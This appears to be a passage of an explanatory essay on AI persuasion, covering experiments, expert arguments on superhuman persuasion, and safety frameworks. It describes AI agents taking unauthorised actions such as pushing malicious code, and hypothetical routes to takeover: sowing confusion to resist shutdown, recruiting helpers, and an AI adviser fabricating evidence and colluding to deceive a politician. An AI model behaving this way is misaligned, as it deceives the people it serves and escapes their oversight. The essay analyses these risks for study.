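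The comparison with humans is less reliable because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI replies, and many people on the forum write quick comments without seriously trying to win a delta. A delta also doesn't show that the new opinion lasted.

Other groups use AI to influence people for profit or politics. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists state-linked workers who use AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, extremist groups that use it to recruit, and influence operations that use it to produce content in many languages. In each case, people chose the goal and used AI to pursue it.

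In July 2026, AISI tested AI agents by giving them a cybersecurity challenge and internet access, without telling them to influence anyone. In 10 of 122 attempts, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One model tried to persuade the person who maintained an open-source project to accept malicious code. An AI in that position needs only one person to approve one change, and a busy maintainer may approve dozens.

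AISI cautions that examples like these don't show how effective AI influence is. To judge that, we would also need to know how many employers, recruits and maintainers said no.

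## Expert arguments about more capable AI

No experiment has tested a persuader far beyond human ability, because no such persuader exists. The closest evidence comes from an AI that beat champion debaters by about five points but lost that lead when researchers slowed it to human speed. Predictions about stronger systems therefore rest on argument. People disagree about how much more persuasive than the best humans an AI could become, and about whether it would need to surpass them to do serious harm.

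### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

Chess rewards skill very reliably. Under the Elo system for rating players, someone rated d points above an opponent should on average score

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

points per game. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Sceptics of superhuman persuasion think that social life is much noisier than this. Famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, so they may just have been the right person at the right time.

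Suppose skill decides one political contest in five and chance decides the rest. Even a player with unlimited intelligence would win only 60% of contests: all of those decided by skill and half of the others (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). Over 100 such contests, though, that player has a 97% chance of winning more than half. Chance therefore gives good protection against an AI that needs one particular person to say yes, but much less against one that can keep trying.

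That calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, and sceptics can fairly object that people learn. In *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a friend of the author makes this objection, arguing that society pushes back against anyone seeking power, whereas software stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it. Sceptics also say that, above a fairly low level of skill, salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making a lot of attempts. This point favours the AI, because software can do both far more cheaply than a salesperson.

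A commenter on the same essay uses the argument from evolution to guess that AI will become superhuman at mathematics long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. Natural selection shaped people to persuade and to resist persuasion, but not to prove theorems. Events so far fit that guess, since AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 but still have only a small lead over expert persuaders. Deliberate attempts to find stronger methods of persuasion have also disappointed. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives the example of MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War programme of mind-control experiments, but says the CIA probably ran it badly.

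However, human persuasive ability evolved within the limits of a brain that runs on about 20 watts and learns from a single lifetime. People also evolved to resist persuasion by other people, not by something much cleverer. Gazelles evolved to escape cheetahs, which doesn't help them against a rifle. A defender of the bandwidth argument can reasonably reply that a rifle kills by a means gazelles never faced, while an AI confined to text has to use the same words as everyone else.

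A third argument is that practice on real people could make language models more persuasive. Models have been trained on an enormous amount of text about people but have had little practice at changing what a particular person does. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 5 million hours of such practice, or 30 million ten-minute conversations. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their persuasive models, so cost doesn't look like a serious obstacle to making models more persuasive in short conversations.

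Long relationships take more money and time. At $20 an hour, half an hour a day for a year costs $3,650 per person. The same $100 million would buy only about 27,000 such relationships, and the developer would wait a year for the results.

Companies that run companion apps get this data free, because their users come voluntarily. But the data mostly record who came back and who paid. Training on such data should produce a chatbot that people like before it produces one that can lead people to a belief someone else has chosen. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o is an example of the first kind. Simulated listeners are a cheaper substitute for real ones. Dezfouli's AI learned to steer real people by practising on simulated ones, although the task only required predicting choices in simple games.

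### The super-Hubbard

The blogger nostalgebraist used the example of cults to argue that persuasion has a ceiling. Nostalgebraist thought an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that it could become a super-Hubbard, able to attract even people who would normally never join a cult.

Scott Alexander, another blogger, replied that the most extreme case on record is rarely the most extreme case possible. Someone in ancient Athens who had never felt a temperature below about 40°F might have concluded that nothing could be colder, but absolute zero is 500 degrees lower. Physicists found that limit through theory and careful experiments, and Alexander wanted similar grounds before accepting a limit on manipulation.

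He is right that a record is weak evidence of a limit. Some human records do sit at the limit. For example, a careful child can play noughts and crosses as well as anyone ever will, which we know because we can prove that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The most successful human is at a natural ceiling only if the task itself, rather than a human limitation, prevents anyone from doing better.

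In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, there is a limit to how often any persuader can win over someone who starts out very doubtful. This limit might protect people from superhuman persuasion, but it assumes that they reason perfectly, and it may be least accurate for people who join cults.

Alexander also denied that Hubbard is the best on record. He argued that we stop calling people cult leaders once they are successful enough. He ranked Hitler higher, because Hitler joined a party of 55 members and became dictator of Germany. He ranked the prophet Muhammad higher still, because Muhammad was a merchant who began by converting his family and friends and ruled Arabia by the time he died. Alexander was crediting Muhammad with a genius for building movements, not accusing him of manipulation. He worries about the level of ability above Muhammad's.

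This ranking is less convincing than the point about temperature, because it measures what leaders achieved, not how much of it they achieved by talking. Hitler's speeches barely moved the vote in the places where he gave them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that winning adult converts is very difficult and that religions have grown mostly by other means, such as high birth rates and conquest. Luck also matters when we pick the most extreme case from billions of people. If 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, about one will get ten heads. Success in several different settings would be better evidence of skill. Muhammad comes closer to that than Hitler, since he won over a second city after his own had driven him out.

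### One persuader for each listener

Another argument for a high ceiling on persuasion applies even if no human was ever more persuasive than Hubbard. Each great persuader fails with most people, but most people might be susceptible to somebody. An AI that combined the strengths of many persuaders would then persuade more people than any one of them.

Suppose 50 very different persuaders can each win over 5% of the population. If falling for one makes a person no more or less likely to fall for another, an AI that imitated the right persuader for each person would win over 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 92%. If the same 5% fall for all 50, it would win over only 5%. The share of people such an AI could persuade therefore depends almost entirely on how much the groups susceptible to each persuader overlap.

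Nobody has measured the overlap for extreme persuasion. Carrillo and colleagues found that people who trust AI and are more agreeable report changing their minds more, which suggests a fair amount of overlap. Some human persuaders also have strengths that are hard for an AI to copy. A veteran may persuade other veterans because he served, and an AI could gain that advantage only by lying, as the accounts on Reddit did.

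Low bandwidth would be little obstacle, because choosing one of 50 persuaders takes less than six bits of information about the listener, and a single typed sentence can carry more than that.

People who expect a high ceiling on persuasion would also point to advantages that no human has. An AI could do far more thinking between messages than a person could, forget nothing, and rehearse each reply on a simulated listener. Picking the best of several drafts is a simple form of rehearsal, and it barely made the commercial models in Hackenburg's experiment more persuasive. A better simulation might help more, but the result gives little support to the idea that extra thinking makes a good persuader irresistible, at least in a nine-minute conversation about politics.

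### Ways round a narrow channel

Even if the sceptics are right that no AI will ever be more than slightly better than people at talking, AI could still do a great deal of harm. Several of the proposed routes also bypass the low bandwidth of language altogether.

An AI that talks to millions of people at once can use small effects in many places, although each conversation is as slow as before. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano said that an AI resisting human control could recruit allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the AI could make the public unsure whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. Creating that kind of doubt takes much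 less persuasion than winning people over.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that an AI could wait through years of failure for a crisis, as Lenin did before war gave him his opportunity.

Sceptics reply that there has been every opportunity for AI to persuade people on a mass scale, but no sign that it has worked. Tadepalli describes hundreds of fake accounts that argued on social media for letting Nvidia sell its chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. This is a fair challenge to claims about present systems, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen in a crisis, when people are frightened and looking for explanations.

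Voice and images add little usable bandwidth, and recorded video is only slightly more persuasive than text, so these media are mainly useful to an AI for faking identity and evidence. *Risks from AI persuasion* concedes that people could fake photographs long before AI, without causing much harm. A fake live call in the voice of someone's daughter is harder to guard against because the listener has only seconds to decide, but a family can defeat it by agreeing on a password in advance.

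### Offering people what they want

An AI could also persuade people by making them better off. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them the evidence. Binder compares such a persuader to a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell shares. The people who trade with the market maker benefit, and the market maker earns a little from every transaction.

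Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate before he became president. The job carried almost no formal authority, and both of Johnson's predecessors had lost their Senate seats. Seniority largely decided who sat on which committee, so many senators had committee seats they didn't much want. Johnson treated all 203 of these seats as tradable. He persuaded senators to swap for assignments they valued more and gained influence in return. He also learned who needed campaign money and who needed a vote to go a certain way.

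The number of possible trades grows much faster than the number of people. The Senate then had 96 members, who form 4,560 pairs, while a million people form about 500 billion, not counting deals among three or more people. No human could search through that many possible trades, but an AI might.

Persuading people with real offers avoids the bandwidth limit, because the benefit itself persuades them and the words only have to describe it. It also gets past epistemic vigilance, which can catch lies but doesn't protect people against a true offer. Many senators disliked and distrusted Johnson but dealt with him anyway because his offers were real.

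Binder worries that sensible individual choices could add up to a bad result. Each person might prefer that the AI not become so powerful, but someone who refuses a deal loses its whole benefit and does almost nothing to stop everyone else from accepting.

The best reply is that AIs would have to compete with each other. If several AIs offer deals, each has to settle for a smaller share of the gains, and people could use an AI of their own to compare the offers. Binder accepts that this might work but fears that a slightly better AI would find better trades, use the proceeds to improve its position and eventually leave the others behind. Another reply is that Johnson had an office that brought senators to him, while an unknown AI in a text window would first have to convince people that it could deliver what it offered.

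### Recruiting people who can do the rest

An AI that can't argue well enough itself could find a person who can. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that it could start with the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are biased towards things they helped to make. A company's models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to hundreds of millions of people, so an AI that won over one chief executive could reach all of that code and all of those people.

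A commenter on the essay imagines a more modest scenario, in which a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, becomes the trusted go-between for several talented people who would not otherwise work together. Those people then introduce the AI to a politician who avoids computers, or discredit someone who wants to restrict it.

An AI that can only send text can still act through human helpers, who can shake hands, spend money and open doors. It only has to communicate enough to recruit and direct them.

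But helpers have aims of their own. For example, the engineer who fell for a Character.AI chatbot later published a warning about it. The commenter who proposed the go-between also had the impression, based only on reading online posts, that people with the most useful skills, such as young engineers and security experts, are unusually resistant to becoming attached to AI. Secrecy is a larger difficulty, because any recruit who changes their mind can expose the others. An AI is therefore much better off if it needs helpers for a week rather than ten years.

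### The government adviser

The argument that is hardest to rebut by pointing to low bandwidth concerns an AI that people already rely on. An online essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI wants to get rid of a human adviser. The AI claims that the adviser, who has served for years, is secretly undermining the politician.

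Other evidence seems consistent with this. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser working short hours. The AI has fabricated a think tank report in which the adviser's foreign policy suggestions turn out badly. Angry emails arrive from constituents, some real and some synthetic. When the politician asks for the case in the adviser's defence, the AI supplies the weakest arguments it can find. The politician also remembers that ignoring the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill cost the state $40 million in emergency repairs.

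Bayes' rule shows why a good record is so powerful. Suppose the politician thinks it 2% likely that the adviser is disloyal, and the AI has been right on 99 out of 100 yes-or-no questions. If the politician assumes that it is just as reliable on this one, the accusation raises the probability to

(0.02 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 67%

The accusation carries at most one bit. The AI used far more bits to earn the politician's trust, but over months of honest work, when nobody had reason to resist. This route avoids the bandwidth limit more fully than any other that uses only words.

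The essay predicts that such an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as dismissing a loyal adviser, but not to believe that 1 + 1 = 3. It assumes a system far beyond today's that outperforms humans at every job they can do remotely and makes AI research 100 times faster.

The essay answers three objections. The first is that governments will be slow to adopt AI. The essay notes that the Pentagon announced in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI on its networks. The second is that people are stubborn. The essay argues that they are stubborn when they have a reason to be, and that officials who trust a very capable AI will outperform colleagues who don't. The third is that the truth will come out anyway. The essay responds that tobacco executives maintained for a long time that smoking was safe, and that the AI may summarise the news and choose which messages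 a politician sees.

Sceptics have a strong reply to the first part of this argument. Human experts already mislead politicians, for example by exaggerating threats in their own field, and democracies have survived. The accused adviser can also go to the politician and ask for proof. And 99 correct answers about roads and budgets don't show that an AI is honest about people, so a careful politician would not apply the 99% figure to the accusation.

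Some of them add that the scenario is about people relying on a competent system and has little to do with persuasive skill. That seems correct, but it makes the scenario harder to dismiss, because a low limit on how persuasive AI can be would then not protect people from it.

Whether an AI can deceive a politician depends largely on whether the politician has a second source. The essay suggests having AIs with conflicting goals check one another, and keeping copies of the same AI from sharing a large memory across government, which would make it harder for them to coordinate a lie. According to the essay, neither measure is likely to be enough, since the AIs might collude and a politician who watches two of them disagree may simply side with a favourite. Even so, Allan Brooks gave up a belief he had built over 300 hours with one chatbot after a second one contradicted it.

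### Forethought's case

One of the fullest recent cases for concern is *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), published by Forethought in December. Linch argues that AI is reasonably likely to exceed the best human persuaders soon, and that this ability is central to many of the earliest ways AI could take over. Such persuasion could also do great damage without a takeover, because people might come to believe false things just when they most need good judgement, or become fixed in preferences they would have abandoned after thinking more carefully.

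Linch's standard for superhuman persuasion is an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, at diplomacy. Linch does not expect hypnosis or secret strings of words. Linch's definition of persuasion also covers changing what people expect others to do. If each general believes that all the others support a coup, they may all come to support it. Telling them so takes only a few words, though they could discover the deception by calling one another.

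Linch gives another reason to think that, outside the laboratory, current AI is less persuasive than professionals. Companies whose work depends on persuasion use language models about as much as other office employers do. If the models were already as good as professional persuaders, Linch would expect these companies to use them much more, as has happened in software.

Tadepalli draws a more sceptical lesson from the gap between experiments and ordinary life. AI has improved fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, and persuasion is one of the few skills that are harder to check for which we can compare test results with real life. Anyone who predicts a much stronger persuader from the test results therefore has to explain why the gap should close.

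In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much AI was speeding up AI research. After the report, Linch came to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before AI could do that research without humans. The order matters because an AI that can build its own successors has less need to persuade people to help it.

*Risks from AI persuasion* estimates how likely AI is to become highly persuasive at least a year before it can make long-term strategic plans. It gives a 15% chance that AI could pass its strictest test, in which a person is warned that an AI may lie and show them fake videos, then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is a 50% chance that the person trusts it above all other sources for the next few days. The essay gives a 30% chance that an AI companion could have as much influence as a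 charismatic partner in the same time frame. It calls these numbers "very made-up" and considers persuasion perhaps a tenth as large a threat as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Linch, by contrast, counts persuasion among the most important abilities to worry about.

### How institutions have judged the risk

OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of four main dangers from AI, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI autonomy. It tracked all four in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, which appeared in December 2023. A model would reach the highest risk level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interests. OpenAI later rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion.

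In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. The new framework tracks only dangers that meet several conditions, including that the harm be measurable, severe, and either sudden or irreversible. A gradual change in public beliefs fits those conditions poorly, even if it is very harmful.

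Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a result. A model could do this while falling far short of OpenAI's old top level, which described something close to arbitrary control.

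In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for advanced AI that also lists harmful manipulation among four specified risks. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must assess these risks. Harmful manipulation here covers attempts to influence large populations or powerful decision-makers. OpenAI signed the code, so it still has to assess this risk in Europe.

Other dangers drove the changes in 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its framework in August after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google introduced lower tiers in September beneath its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for misalignment. In Britain, AISI has a team that works specifically on human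 influence and has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants over two years.
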